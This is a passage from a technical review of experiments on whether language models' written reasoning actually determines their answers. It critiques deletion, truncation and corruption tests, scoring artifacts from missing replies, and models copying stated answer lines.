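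The middle column is odd because writing sub-questions in one text barely changed the truncation score but tripled the effect of a mistake. The band example suggests a possible explanation. If the date 2004 is missing, the model can still supply it, using the original question and its knowledge of the band. But if the text gives 1994 as the year Paramore formed, the model has a specific false date to compare with 1996. A format could therefore increase the model's response to false information without much affecting its response to missing information.

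Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested only one model, and they had no independent record of how it reached its answers. Their results show that the format affected how much the answers depended on the written reasoning, but not that factored decomposition described the model's internal process more accurately.

### Longer reasoning and longer tasks

Rationales in 2023 were a few sentences long, but newer reasoning models can write thousands of words before answering. Much of that text seems to have little effect on the answer. *Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) cut a model's reasoning at points where the model had been unsure what to write next. The most severe cut removed 67.4% of the reasoning and lowered accuracy by only 8.6%.

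*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) compares text from before and after the point at which a model settles on its answer. On problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, the experimenters corrupted 20% of the numbers and forced the model to answer. The model kept its answer in 61% of runs when the corrupted numbers came before that point, and in 95% when they came after it. In the later text, the model often seemed to question or recheck its result.

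These averages don't show that all later reasoning is dispensable. A check that finds no error leaves the answer unchanged, but the model has to run the check to determine whether there is an error. The averages also come from single questions with one final answer, where the task is finished once the model has found the answer.

A model may need its earlier reasoning again during a long task. *Deletion Sensitivity Is a Property of the Model* (2026) studied eight models that used software tools over several turns. Li, Jia and colleagues deleted the reasoning from all earlier turns but kept the model's actions and the results. This happens in practice because companies have different rules for storing reasoning, and a conversation can lose its reasoning when it moves from one company's model to another's.

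Deleting the reasoning changed task success by anywhere from a loss of 51.3 percentage points to a gain of 3.9. Model size did not explain the difference, since the effect varied by up to 51.5 points among three models with 32 billion parameters. Some models' reasoning evidently contained plans or other useful information that they could not recover from the actions and results, while other models did no worse without it. Li and colleagues recommend testing each new model separately, with one run that keeps the reasoning and one that deletes it.

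### One sentence at a time

Truncation and full deletion don't show which sentences matter. In *When AI Shows Its Work, Is It Actually Working?*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) removed single sentences from the rationales of 10 recent models on four tasks. They later expanded the study to 16 models and six tasks in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*. The six tasks were classifying film reviews as positive or negative, sorting news stories into four topics, GSM8K, and three sets of multiple-choice questions on medicine, common sense and science.

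On GSM8K, removing a sentence of reasoning changed the answer of OpenAI's o4-mini 87.5% of the time, compared with 4.8% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6-R. Claude's rate on the other five tasks ranged from 1.7% on medical questions to 14.8% on film reviews.

Basu and Chakraborty divide the results into three modes. In *genuine* reasoning, removing a step often changes the answer. In *scaffolding*, the rationale helps only as a whole. In *decorative* reasoning, the model would have given much the same answer without the rationale. They class o4-mini's reasoning as genuine and suggest that training determines whether a model's reasoning is genuine.

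Results from small models give this picture some support. Six models with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters had an average necessity of 55% on GSM8K, consistent with the earlier finding that less capable models depend more on their reasoning. In one problem, a woman's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four, and sells the rest for $2 each, earning $18. With the subtraction step removed, Qwen3-0.6B answered $32, which is the price of all 16 eggs, so it had apparently skipped the subtraction. A specific error like this is good evidence that the model needed the missing step.

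For several larger models, the numbers are harder to believe.

### Answers that may never have arrived

The film-review task has only two possible answers, so random guessing would match the original answer half the time. When o4-mini saw a single sentence of its rationale, it matched its original answer only 1.6% of the time. If those replies were all valid answers, o4-mini reversed its judgment in more than 98% of cases. The prompt also included the review, so o4-mini could have ignored the sentence and classified the review again.

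Shuffling the sentences gave a similar result. It changed 91% of o4-mini's answers on a two-way task, although a shuffled rationale still contains every sentence, including any that states the conclusion. Random guessing would have changed about 50%. The scoring program probably counted many replies with no readable answer as changes, because an empty reply differs from a label such as "negative".

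The scaffolding category has the same problem. Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2.5 scored between 0% and 3% without a rationale, although guessing would have scored 50% on film reviews. This figure is even less plausible because, in the first version of the study, Kimi recovered its original answer 79.5% of the time when it saw a review and one sentence of its rationale. One sentence could hardly turn a model that was almost always wrong about reviews into one that was usually consistent. If most of the replies without a rationale were missing, there is no evidence that the rationale raised Kimi's accuracy so much.

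The methods section is consistent with this explanation but doesn't confirm it. Basu and Chakraborty describe how their software finds an answer in a reply, but not how it handles replies without one. They kept the question visible in both the necessity and sufficiency tests, and their 15-character filter left most answer lines in place.

o4-mini's answers could have gone missing in at least two ways. Reasoning models write hidden text before their visible reply, and the length limit that Basu and Chakraborty used for o4-mini covers both, so the visible reply is empty if the hidden text uses up the limit. The answers could also have been blocked by the content filter on Microsoft's Azure service, through which they accessed o4-mini. In another experiment, they replaced the film reviews with arithmetic problems to avoid that filter. If the filter also blocked film-review prompts in the deletion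 test, that would explain the film-review results without casting doubt on the GSM8K results.

The 87.5% figure may count missing replies as changed answers. A GSM8K answer can be any number, so there is no guessing rate that would reveal missing replies. The figure is still suspect because o4-mini could see the question, the arithmetic was at grade-school level, and the model could reason privately before each reply. If the figure is right, o4-mini usually gave a different answer to an easy problem after seeing almost all of its own solution. This is possible, but it would be convincing only if the original replies showed different numbers rather than blanks.

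### Scores that look like guessing

The multiple-choice and news results raise a related suspicion. Imagine a model that picks one of four options at random every time, whatever the prompt. It would be right 25% of the time. Removing a sentence would appear to change its answer 75% of the time, and a single sentence would appear to recover the answer 25% of the time. Some of the reported results are close to this:

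| Model and task | Accuracy | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice among four options | 25% | 75% | 25% |
| Nemotron-Ultra, medical questions | 26.2% | 73.2% | 24.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.5, news topics (first version, 42 stories) | 31.0% | 76.2% | 23.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, news topics | 35.6% | 75.8% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, medical questions | 41.6% | 64.6% | 22.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6-R, medical questions | 93.4% | 1.7% | 88.9% |

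Gemini 2.5 Pro and Nemotron-Ultra are large, capable models, so it would be surprising if they did little better than chance on tasks where others scored 80% to 95%. The scoring program may have misread their replies. For multiple-choice questions, it took the last option letter in the text as the answer. If a reply broke off while the model was still comparing options, the program would have recorded whichever option the model had mentioned last.

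Basu and Chakraborty read some of these figures as signs of genuine reasoning. In the first version, they included MiniMax's result on news topics among these, though they called it preliminary. They also suggested that Nemotron-Ultra, which answered only 43% of GSM8K problems correctly, really did reason step by step but often made errors. Either unreliable reasoning or unreadable replies could produce low accuracy and high necessity, and the scores alone can't distinguish between them.

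Another pattern in the scores suggests that some replies contained no answer. If a share $f$ of replies had no answer and every other reply matched the original, necessity would be $f$, sufficiency would be $1-f$, and shuffling would appear to change a share $f$ of the answers. In the first version, MiniMax had a necessity of 37.1% on film reviews and a sufficiency of 60.7%, and shuffling changed 38.1% of its answers. On GSM8K, the three figures were 28.4%, 70.5% and 26.8%. Nemotron-Ultra's were 88.7%, 11.1% and 90.8%. Each set roughly fits a single value of $f$.

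Some results don't follow the pattern. On film reviews, Nemotron-Ultra had a necessity of 6.4% and a sufficiency of 68.0%, which no single value of $f$ could produce. The small models on GSM8K had a necessity of 55% and a sufficiency of 14%, but if missing replies alone had caused the 55%, sufficiency would have been about 45%. Basu and Chakraborty also describe a review, "very, very slow", for which MiniMax switched to "positive" after they removed certain sentences. The change may have been real, but their program took the last sentiment word in a reply, and one of MiniMax's sentences about this review was "No positive or neutral modifiers present". A reply that ended there would also have counted as "positive".

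The SLRC score would count missing replies as successes. Under the same assumptions, it equals $f \times (1-(1-f))$, or $f^2$, so a model whose test replies were all blank would receive the perfect score of 1. The Reasoning Integrity Score would have the same error because it multiplies SLRC by how often a model resists a suggested wrong answer.

### How other experimenters handled missing answers

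Other recent experiments show that missing answers are common enough to matter. In *Same question, different history* (2026), which compares models' answers in different languages, GLM-5.1 gave a complete answer only about 23% of the time and MiniMax-M2.7 about 80% of the time when hidden reasoning was on and output length was limited. The rates rose to about 95% and 99% after the experimenters switched off hidden reasoning for both models and raised MiniMax's limit.

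*Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) tested whether reasoning would stop a model from making a particular mistake, such as advising someone to walk to a car wash without considering how the car would get there. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, reasoning did not appear to help, and the model committed to the wrong answer in 85% to 100% of cases. Missing answers almost reversed this conclusion. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, the rate was 45% to 95%, depending on the condition, which made reasoning seem to help. But 35 replies had no answer, and when the experimenters read them, they found that 31 had reached the token limit.

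Excluding unreadable replies is better than counting them as changes, but it limits the results to the remaining cases. *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026), which tracks how models interpret words such as "some" as their reasoning proceeds, excludes 1,163 pieces of reasoning from one Qwen model because the model gave an invalid answer at one or more cutting points. It warns of this limit on that model's results and bases its main claim on other models. Li and colleagues similarly excluded sessions that failed for technical reasons and listed how many valid sessions each model had.

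The simplest remedy for the SLRC study would be to score every reply as the same answer, a different answer or no readable answer, and to report all three. Basu and Chakraborty offer to share the raw replies on request, so other researchers could do this without rerunning the models.

Such a check would probably change the results for o4-mini, Kimi and the models with scores near chance much more than those for Claude. Counting missing answers as changes can make necessity look too high, but it cannot explain a figure as low as Claude's 4.8%. Claude's answers did tend to stay the same when a sentence was removed. It is less clear whether its reasoning was decorative. Its solution to the egg problem first found that 9 eggs remained, then multiplied 9 by $2 to get $18. Claude could copy the answer from the second step if the first was removed, and only had to double 9 if the second was removed.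 To reduce this kind of leakage, *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* tested each step alone and discarded those that gave away the answer before measuring which groups of steps were sufficient.

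## Does a changed answer show lost computation or only a lost statement of the answer?

Damage to the end of a solution usually affects both the final calculation and the answer line. In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia tried to find out which one matters, mostly with GSM8K problems whose solutions end in an answer line.

### Taking away the answer line

Garcia gave Qwen 2.5-3B, a small open-weight model, each problem with a finished solution and asked for the answer. The model was right 97% of the time with an intact solution and 6% of the time with none, so it needed the text. Garcia then put errors into the beginning, middle or end of the solutions, and repeated the test on solutions without an answer line.

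| Solution in view | Accuracy with answer line | Accuracy without answer line |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Errors in the opening | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Errors in the middle | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| Errors at the end | 0.21 | 0.92 |

In the first column of results, where the answer line was present, errors in the last steps lowered accuracy by 0.76 and errors elsewhere did not lower it. Without the answer line, errors in the last steps lowered accuracy by only 0.04, slightly less than errors in the middle. The first column alone therefore doesn't show that the last steps account for nearly all the computation.

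The paper is inconsistent about how many problems the 0.76 is based on. The abstract gives 300 matched examples, but according to an appendix both versions used the same 100. The table that reports the figure gives 100, and a note to another table gives 300 only for the version without the answer line. The tables are probably right, because the 95% interval for the drop, 0.67 to 0.84, is about as wide as 100 problems would make it, whereas 300 would give roughly 0.71 to 0.81. So the 0.76 almost certainly comes from 100 problems and the 0.04 from 300. This makes Garcia's headline figure, a 19-fold reduction, less exact than it looks, but the conclusion doesn't depend on it, since the low end of the interval for the 0.76 is still about nine times the high end of the interval for the 0.04, which is 0.07.

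A more serious question is whether the 0.04 drop measures the effect of damaging the last calculation. Garcia replaced the answer line with a filler sentence, which sometimes caused problems of its own, and attributes some odd results to errors at the end overwriting the filler. If the errors fell mainly on the filler, the last calculation stayed intact, and a small drop would be no surprise. In the pencil problem, this would be like replacing step 3 with "The calculation above gives the result" and then damaging that sentence while leaving "408 minus 38 is 370" in view. The experiment is good evidence that the answer line caused most of the 0.76 drop, but weak evidence that the last calculation was unimportant.

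Garcia found the same pattern with other material. On 100 competition problems, errors at the end of the solution lowered the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model from 0.69 to 0.06. With the stated answer removed, errors at the end lowered accuracy only from 0.54 to 0.51, while errors in the middle lowered it to 0.39. The effect is not limited to copying digits, since it also appeared on 150 commonsense questions with answers in words, such as "grateful". Errors in the last step, which stated the answer, cut Qwen 2.5-3B's accuracy from 0.82 to 0.29, while errors in the step before it made no difference.

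Deleting a calculation can also leave the model's answer unchanged, because the model can copy it from an answer line that survives the edit. Such lines usually survived in Basu and Chakraborty's single-sentence deletions.

Garcia presents the GSM8K experiment as a rerun of Lanham and colleagues' method, but the problem mainly affects their truncation test. The first cut in that test usually removed a statement of the answer, and may have measured little beyond the effect of losing that statement. Their mistake test is less affected because it left no old answer line for the model to copy.

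The confound may also affect claims about where reasoning is fragile. In *Not All Errors Are Created Equal* (2025), a wrong number in the last of four steps lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on GSM8K by 51.69%, compared with 14.64% for a wrong number in the second. The proposed explanation is that models commit to a line of reasoning and can no longer correct themselves. But if the fourth step also states the answer, copying it would produce the same pattern. Repeating the test without that statement would help distinguish the two explanations.

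### Right reasoning with a wrong answer

Garcia also varied the reasoning and the answer line independently, with 300 problems for each combination. The table gives Qwen 2.5-3B's accuracy.

| | Right answer line | Wrong answer line |
|---|---|---|
| Right reasoning | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Wrong reasoning | 0.95 | 0.02 |

The model almost always answered correctly when the reasoning was wrong but the answer line was right. It was correct much less often when the reasoning was right but the answer line was wrong, and in 56% of those cases it repeated the wrong number. Qwen3-8B behaved similarly, with an accuracy of 0.99 in the first condition and 0.35 in the second.

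Garcia concludes from this that the quality of the reasoning matters far less than the answer line. But the evidence for the small effect of reasoning is the difference between 1.00 and 0.95, which comes from cases where the model could copy a right answer. When the answer line was wrong, good reasoning raised accuracy from 0.02 to 0.40, so in many cases the steps did help the model avoid repeating a wrong answer.

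They may have helped only because the last step also contained the right number. Liu (2026), in *The Readout Shortcut*, examines this possibility in three models of 1 to 3 billion parameters. Liu placed a solution at the start of the model's reply, followed by a marker that introduces the final answer, and let the model fill in the number. Liu used only problems the model had originally solved.

When Liu changed every number in the solution except the right answer, Qwen and Llama still answered correctly at least 99% of the time. Gemma scored 58%, compared with 60% on the original text. When Liu instead kept the intermediate numbers and replaced the answer wherever it occurred, accuracy fell to about 8% for Qwen and Llama and 1% for Gemma.

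Next, Liu cut each solution off before the right answer first appeared. With correct intermediate results and no answer to copy, the models scored 40%, 18% and 6%, compared with 11%, 2% and 1% when they had no solution. So the models, Qwen especially, could use the intermediate results, but they made almost no use of them when there was a wrong answer to copy. In about three-quarters of the problems they recovered, the answer was one operation away from the last number they were shown, so they had copied a wrong result when they could have done that last step.

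This test is cleaner than removing the answer line because no copy of the answer survives. It also casts some doubt on how to interpret Garcia's score of 0.96 for intact solutions without an answer line. Garcia's model was about twice the size of Liu's Qwen, so it should score higher, but 0.96 is high enough to suggest that it often copied the answer from the end of the last calculation.

The models copied a wrong number more often when it looked like an answer and when it came last. In Liu's experiments, Qwen gave the wrong number 89% of the time when it followed "the answer is", 45% when it stood alone, and 21% when it followed "Note:". In Garcia's, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model followed a wrong answer in 59% of cases when it ended the solution, but in only 2% when it was in a heading before the question. A content-free sentence in the final position did not lead a model to the wrong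 number in any of 100 cases.

Liu also offers a less convincing piece of evidence. When the models wrote their own solutions without interference, their final answers matched the last number in their reasoning 96% to 97% of the time, and more than 90% of the time even when the answers were wrong. Liu takes the match on wrong answers as a sign of copying, but a model that miscalculated and then reported its result would produce the same match.

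### Solutions that do not restate the answer

If the end of a solution seems so important because it contains an answer line, it should matter less in solutions without one. To test this, Garcia wrote 60 synthetic problems whose solutions begin by assigning values to letters, as in "Let A = 17", and end without restating the answer.

On these problems, Microsoft's Phi-3-mini scored 0.80 with intact solutions, 0.70 with errors at the end, 0.72 with errors in the middle and 0.03 with errors in the opening. On GSM8K, the same model had instead been most sensitive to errors at the end.

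The two sets of problems differ in more than their answer lines. In the synthetic ones, every later step uses values from the opening, so the opening would probably matter in any format. Garcia therefore added answer lines to the end of the synthetic solutions, leaving the reasoning steps unchanged. A correct answer line raised accuracy from 0.17 to 0.57, while a wrong one reduced it to zero, and the model repeated the wrong answer 62% of the time.

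Phi-3-mini scored 0.03 when the opening of the solution was damaged, but 0.23 from the question alone. If the errors had only deprived it of information, it could have fallen back on the question. It probably calculated with the false values, which would be evidence of computation while reading. Garcia did not check whether the wrong answers were the ones that the false values imply.

### Larger models resist more often

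In another experiment, Garcia kept the reasoning correct and put a wrong number only in the answer line. The last column shows how often each model gave that number as its answer.

| Model | Problems | Accuracy from question alone | Accuracy with right line | Accuracy with wrong line | Followed wrong line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-3B | 500 | 6% | 97% | 28% | 63% |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 200 | 5% | 99% | 0% | 100% |
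| Mistral-7B | 500 | 5% | 100% | 2% | 98% |
| Qwen3-8B | 100 | 0% | 100% | 27% | 73% |
| Qwen3-14B | 200 | 8% | 100% | 52% | 48% |
| Phi-4-14B | 100 | 0% | 85% | 39% | 30% |
| Qwen 2.5-14B | 100 | 27% | 100% | 93% | 6% |
| Qwen 2.5-32B | 100 | 30% | 96% | 94% | 1% |

The fall from 100% at 7 billion parameters to 1% at 32 billion is partly an effect of the set-up. The 100% for the 7-billion Qwen model comes from a version of the test with a more forceful wrong line. It also counts replies that put a minus sign in front of the wrong number, a quirk of this model in that version. Only 30% of replies matched the wrong number exactly, although none of the 200 gave the right answer. On the same 100 problems with the same wording, the Qwen 2.5 models followed the wrong line in 59% of cases at 7 billion parameters, 6% at 14 billion and 1% at 32 billion.

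The 32-billion-parameter model could answer 30% of the problems without a solution, which might explain some of its resistance to the wrong line. Among the 70 problems it could not answer that way, Garcia found that it was still right on 93% and followed the wrong line in only one. It must have relied on the reasoning steps, either by calculating from them or by reading the right number from the last one.

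Garcia also concludes that the difference between formats disappears at 32 billion parameters. The data don't establish this, because the results for errors in different positions include that model only on solutions without an answer line. On those solutions, errors also made little difference for most of the smaller models.

Training to follow instructions does not seem to cause the copying. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model without that training followed the wrong line in 90% of cases, compared with 59% for the trained version. Garcia suggests the copying comes from the original training on text, where a sentence that states an answer is normally right.

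How the wrong number is introduced also matters. In Liu's tests, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model copied an added wrong number in only 9.5% of cases, far below the rates in Garcia's tests. Liu kept the sentence that gave the right answer and added the wrong number after it, whereas Garcia replaced that sentence. A model of this size may be able to choose the better of two stated answers, but still copy a wrong one when no other answer is stated.

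All these tests used open-weight models of at most 32 billion parameters, and the evidence from larger reasoning models is mixed. In *Process or Result?*, Cui, Hooi and colleagues (2025) changed one digit in the result of a long multiplication and gave the altered reasoning back to DeepSeek-R1 as its own earlier thinking. The model adopted the false product even though the steps before it were correct. OpenAI's o3-mini resisted better on word problems, but there were only six. In *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026), by contrast, reasoning models kept 83.3% accuracy when the experimenters added three false answers for each appearance of the true one. Larger models probably resist false answers better, but nobody has established a size above which an experimenter can ignore the answer line.

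Garcia's study also has a single author, and several of its comparisons use 60 or 100 problems. In the smaller models, the direct effect of a wrong answer line is too large for these limitations to matter much, and Liu found the same effect independently. The estimates for the models with 14 and 32 billion parameters are much less certain.

### Copying an answer after working it out

These results don't show that the reasoning was unnecessary. A person might need every line of working to do a multiplication on a whiteboard, but if they later found "The answer is 370" at the bottom, they would report it without redoing the multiplication.

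Garcia also tested the writing stage by having Qwen 2.5-3B write its own solutions to 200 GSM8K problems and making it answer after each step. It was right 1.5% of the time before the first step, 2% after the first, 14% after the second, 27% after the third and 56% with the complete solution. Of the problems it eventually solved, it could answer only 3.5% correctly after one step. The 7-billion-parameter version could answer 4.1% of the problems it eventually solved at that point.

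Garcia bases the statement that models settle fewer than 5% of answers early on these figures. They are evidence against the idea that these models decide on an answer and then write a justification for it. But "early" refers only to the first step, and the count excludes problems that the model got wrong, where it might have settled on a mistaken answer at the start. The samples are also small, so the true rates could be as high as 9% or 10%. The gradual rise suggests that the models were working towards the answer as they wrote, but it doesn't show that they needed any particular step.

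Garcia then gave the same 3-billion-parameter model 147 of its own solutions that had reached the right answer, with the answer line changed to a wrong one. The model followed the wrong line 69% of the time, even though it could seldom have known the right answer without writing the steps. Copying the answer from a finished solution is therefore poor evidence about how the model reached its answer when it wrote the solution.

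von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, tested the writing stage directly, with nine reasoning models and problems that all of them could solve. They altered one step, for example by adding a wrong inference or an invented mathematical fact, deleted everything after it, and had the model carry on. The models usually still reached the right answer, often after writing something like "wait" or "let me check". Recovery was less reliable when the edit came early, and some kinds of edit more than doubled the length of the reasoning. A model that can check its work may reject an error that it would have repeated if the experimenter had demanded an immediate answer.

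### Changing 408 to 418

A corruption test is more informative if the experimenter works out in advance which answer the false value implies. In the pencil problem, suppose the experimenter changes step 1 to read "17 times 24 is 418". A model that uses this number and subtracts 38 will answer 380.

The experimenter must remove step 2 because it contains both the old value and the answer. The experimenter then runs the model on two prompts, one with the question and the altered step 1, and another that also includes the original answer line.

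| Model's answer | Question and altered step 1 | The same, followed by "The answer is 370" |
|---|---|---|
| 380 | It subtracted 38 from the false value | It did so even though the stated answer disagreed |
| 370 | It worked from the question, or noticed the error and corrected it | It copied the answer line, or worked from the question |
| 418 | It copied the last number without finishing the problem | It copied the intermediate result instead of the stated answer |
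| Anything else | It made another mistake, or the edit confused it | It made another mistake, or the contradiction confused it |

The two versions are most useful as a pair. If the model answers 380 without the answer line and 370 with it, it can calculate from the written value but uses a stated answer instead when there is one. Garcia's and Liu's results suggest that many small models would do this. If it answers 380 both times, that is strong evidence that it calculates from the step as written, because copying the answer line would have given 370. If it answers 370 both times, it isn't using the false value, but it may be copying the answer line when there is one, or solving the problem from the question in both versions.

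A wrong answer line can separate these last two explanations. Suppose the line is "The answer is 350." The question leads to 370, the altered step to 380 and the answer line to 350, so the reply shows which of the three the model relied on. An ordinary deletion test can't do this, because the question, the steps and the answer line all lead to the same number.

A false value is a poor test if the model often gives the resulting answer anyway. The imaginary model from the scoring examples gave 380 a probability of 0.45 even when step 1 was correct. If it answered 380 about half the time after the change to 418, the experimenter would learn almost nothing. One remedy is to use several false values. If 418 leads to 380, 428 to 390 and 458 to 420, an ordinary mistake is no longer a plausible explanation.

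The false value should also be consistent with the rest of the text. If 408 remains somewhere, the model can use it to correct the false value. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) compares errors that appear once, which earlier text can expose, with errors that carry through the later steps. The hypothesis is that models will recover less often in the second case, because repetition makes the error look like a correct result.

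Even if the answer clearly changes to 380, this shows only that the model uses the number in step 1 when that number is wrong. In the original run, the model may have had 408 from both the text and its own internal arithmetic, and either could have been enough. The result is also ambiguous if the answer does not change, since a model might reject 418 because it is false and still depend on the correct 408 in the original text.

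### Studies that predict the new answer

In *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025) ran a test of this kind on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that they had trained to do long multiplication and to find the best path through a grid of numbers. They replaced one intermediate number with a random one, let the model continue, and compared the result with a simulation. In one example, they changed a carried digit from 2 to 4 while the model was multiplying 8493 by 7, and it wrote 59471 instead of 59451, matching the simulation.

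The predictions succeeded more often for grids than for multiplication, so Zhu and colleagues examined the failures. The largest group involved easy calculations. For example, when the model was multiplying 7967 by 1000, they changed a carried digit from 0 to 9. The next digit changed as expected, but the line's final result did not. The model had apparently learned to copy a number when multiplying it by 1, without using the digits it had just worked out. The test had therefore identified written values that did not affect the result. However, a model trained on a fixed procedure may depend on its steps more than a general model does.

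Xin's box puzzle applies the same logic to general models, and the largest ones nearly always gave the answer that a false arrangement implied. Results from more varied tasks are less favourable. *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on four tasks where a fixed rule leads from the intermediate work to the answer. In one task, the model traces the variables in a short program and then gives the output. The experimenters changed a value in the trace and calculated what the output should now be.

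Before the edit, the largest model, Qwen3-235B, gave the output its own trace implied 74% of the time. After the edit, it gave the newly implied output only 17% of the time. The program and its input were still in the prompt, so a strong model could run the code itself and ignore the trace. On a chemistry marking task, where the score is the total for the items the model ticked on a list, Qwen3-235B's answers agreed with the list 83% of the time both before and after the edits. It was probably less able to ignore its written work on this task, because models generally marked poorly without the list.

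Two features of this study complicate the comparison. The figures after editing combine cases where the experimenters introduced an error with cases where they corrected one, and most models followed the introduced errors more readily than the corrections. A model that fails to give the implied answer may also have tried to apply the rule and made a mistake. When Somov and colleagues let the models pass their work to a tool that applied the rule, most of the discrepancy disappeared.

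Arguments in ordinary language may have no number to change. In *RFEval*, Han, Lee and Do (2026) instead inserted flawed reasoning that supports one particular wrong answer, using 7,186 problems from law, medicine, mathematics and other fields. For the logic problems, the instructions for writing this reasoning forbade stating the final label, which kept an answer line out of the edit. However, their measure of causal influence counts any change in the model's position, not just a change to the answer the inserted reasoning supports, so it provides less specific evidence than a move from 370 to 380.

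Many corruption tests could become more specific with little extra work. In *Fragile Thoughts* (2026), arithmetic errors in intermediate steps lowered accuracy by 18% on average. That average alone doesn't show whether a model used the false number or the error merely disrupted its reasoning. In one of the paper's examples, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini carries a false intermediate value through the remaining calculations to a wrong final answer, which shows that it used the number. Experimenters who know the false value could count such cases across the whole dataset.

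### Three checks for a corruption test

Garcia recommends three checks before anyone treats the most sensitive part of a rationale as the place where the model does its calculation.

The first is to measure question-only accuracy, since a model that does about as well without the rationale may be bypassing it.

The second is to record where the rationale states the answer. Searching for "The answer is" would find step 3 of the pencil problem but miss the 370 at the end of step 2, so it is safer to search for the answer itself. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026), which tests models that grade solutions, does this in one condition, where it replaces the correct final number with the same wrong one everywhere in the solution. Separate conditions damage only the reasoning or only the final answer. Even a complete search for the answer would miss less direct statements, such as a multiple-choice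 rationale that reveals D by ruling out options A, B and C.

The third check is to corrupt the opening, the middle and the end separately and report all three results. Garcia also recommends repeating the sweep without the answer line. If the most sensitive position then changes, the first result probably reflected where the answer was stated.

One of Garcia's results does not pass the first check. On the synthetic problems, Qwen 2.5-3B scored 0.18 with a solution and 0.08 without one. With only 60 problems, that difference could be due to chance. Qwen was also most sensitive to errors in the opening, but Garcia treats this result as only descriptive and bases the reversal on Phi-3-mini, which clearly needed the solutions.

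## Can the edit itself change the answer?

Suppose an experimenter masks the result of step 1 in the pencil problem, so that the rationale begins "17 times 24 is [MASK]". If the model's answer changes, the cause may be the loss of the 408, but it may also be that the edited text is unlike the model's usual input. A deletion test can't distinguish these causes without some measure of the edit's own effect.

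### Covered photographs

The objection was first worked out for image classifiers. Researchers tested which pixels a classifier relied on by covering the supposedly important ones and measuring how far accuracy fell. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues pointed out in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) that a partly covered photograph doesn't resemble those the classifier learned from, so accuracy might fall even if the covered pixels were useless.

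Their test used ResNet-50, a standard image classifier that labelled 76.68% of ordinary test images correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with an average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. They then trained the same kind of network from scratch on images with 90% of the pixels replaced, and it reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels evidently held most of the information a classifier needs, so lost information can explain only a small part of the first drop in accuracy.

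Hooker and colleagues proposed remove-and-retrain. This method covers the pixels that an importance method ranks highest in both the training and test images, then trains and tests new networks on the edited images. Covering the pixels that a good ranking puts first should lower the networks' accuracy more than covering random pixels. Three popular importance methods that had seemed to work without retraining did no better than random on this test.

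The drawback, which Hooker and colleagues acknowledge, is that the retrained network is not the one under investigation. This matters in one of their own demonstrations, where each example consisted of 16 numbers and only four carried any signal about the label. Covering the other 12 quickly ruined the original model's accuracy but did not reduce it after retraining, and they treat the first result as misleading. But their formula adds the same source of noise to all 16 numbers, so a model can use the 12 to cancel noise in the four. The original model probably did rely on the 12, and the retrained model learned to predict the label without them.

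Retraining can also introduce new clues. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) notes that the new network can learn from the positions of the missing pixels, and *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that remove-and-retrain is biased towards blurry importance maps. For rationales, the change of model seems the more serious problem, because a language model trained on solutions with missing steps might learn to fill the gaps. Its performance would then reveal little about whether the original model depended on those steps.

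### Why unfamiliar text is a problem

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, agree that unfamiliar inputs are a problem but reject this account of why. They argue that if an experimenter replaces some words and a single trained model's prediction changes, the replacement undoubtedly caused the change. In their view, asking what the model would have done if such inputs had been familiar means asking about a different model.

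Hase and colleagues' own objection is that predictions on inputs unlike the training data depend partly on accidents, such as the random numbers the model started from. Yet someone who hears that a word was important to a prediction assumes that this reflects what the model learned from its data. In their example, a model classifies single words as positive or negative. If an experimenter replaces each word with [MASK], every comparison uses the model's prediction for [MASK], and nothing in the training data taught the model whether [MASK] is positive.

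One proposed remedy is to include texts with missing words in the original training. For every training text, the model is also trained on a copy with the same label but most of the words removed at random. This lowered ordinary accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points on six datasets, and raised accuracy on texts with missing words by up to 22.9 points. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages, it also lowered the comprehensiveness (a deletion score) of explanations found by random search from 55.8 to 31.6 points. The earlier score may have partly measured the model's reaction to gaps. But the new training could also have taught the model to use more of the passage, in which case each score could be accurate for the model it was measured on.

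Hase and colleagues also compared five ways of removing words: cutting them out, replacing them with [MASK], replacing their internal representations with zeros, blocking attention to them, and averaging over plausible substitutes. On models with ordinary training, [MASK] and blocked attention lowered accuracy the least. For one model on film reviews, cutting words out lowered accuracy by up to 4.72 points more than blocking attention did.

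That recommendation is for BERT and RoBERTa, which were trained to predict masked words. Most models that write chains of thought had no such training, so [MASK] is just an unusual string in their input. Even so, *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) masks words in prompts for large language models and calls this a clean baseline without artifacts.

Masks can affect performance even in a model trained on them. *Masks Can Be Distracting* (2025) studies LLaDA, which writes by gradually filling in masked positions. Extra masks in the input lowered performance by up to 23 points in one version of LLaDA and 27 in another, compared with up to 3 and 10 for dots. In a second model, Dream, masks and dots had largely similar effects.

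### Text the model did not write

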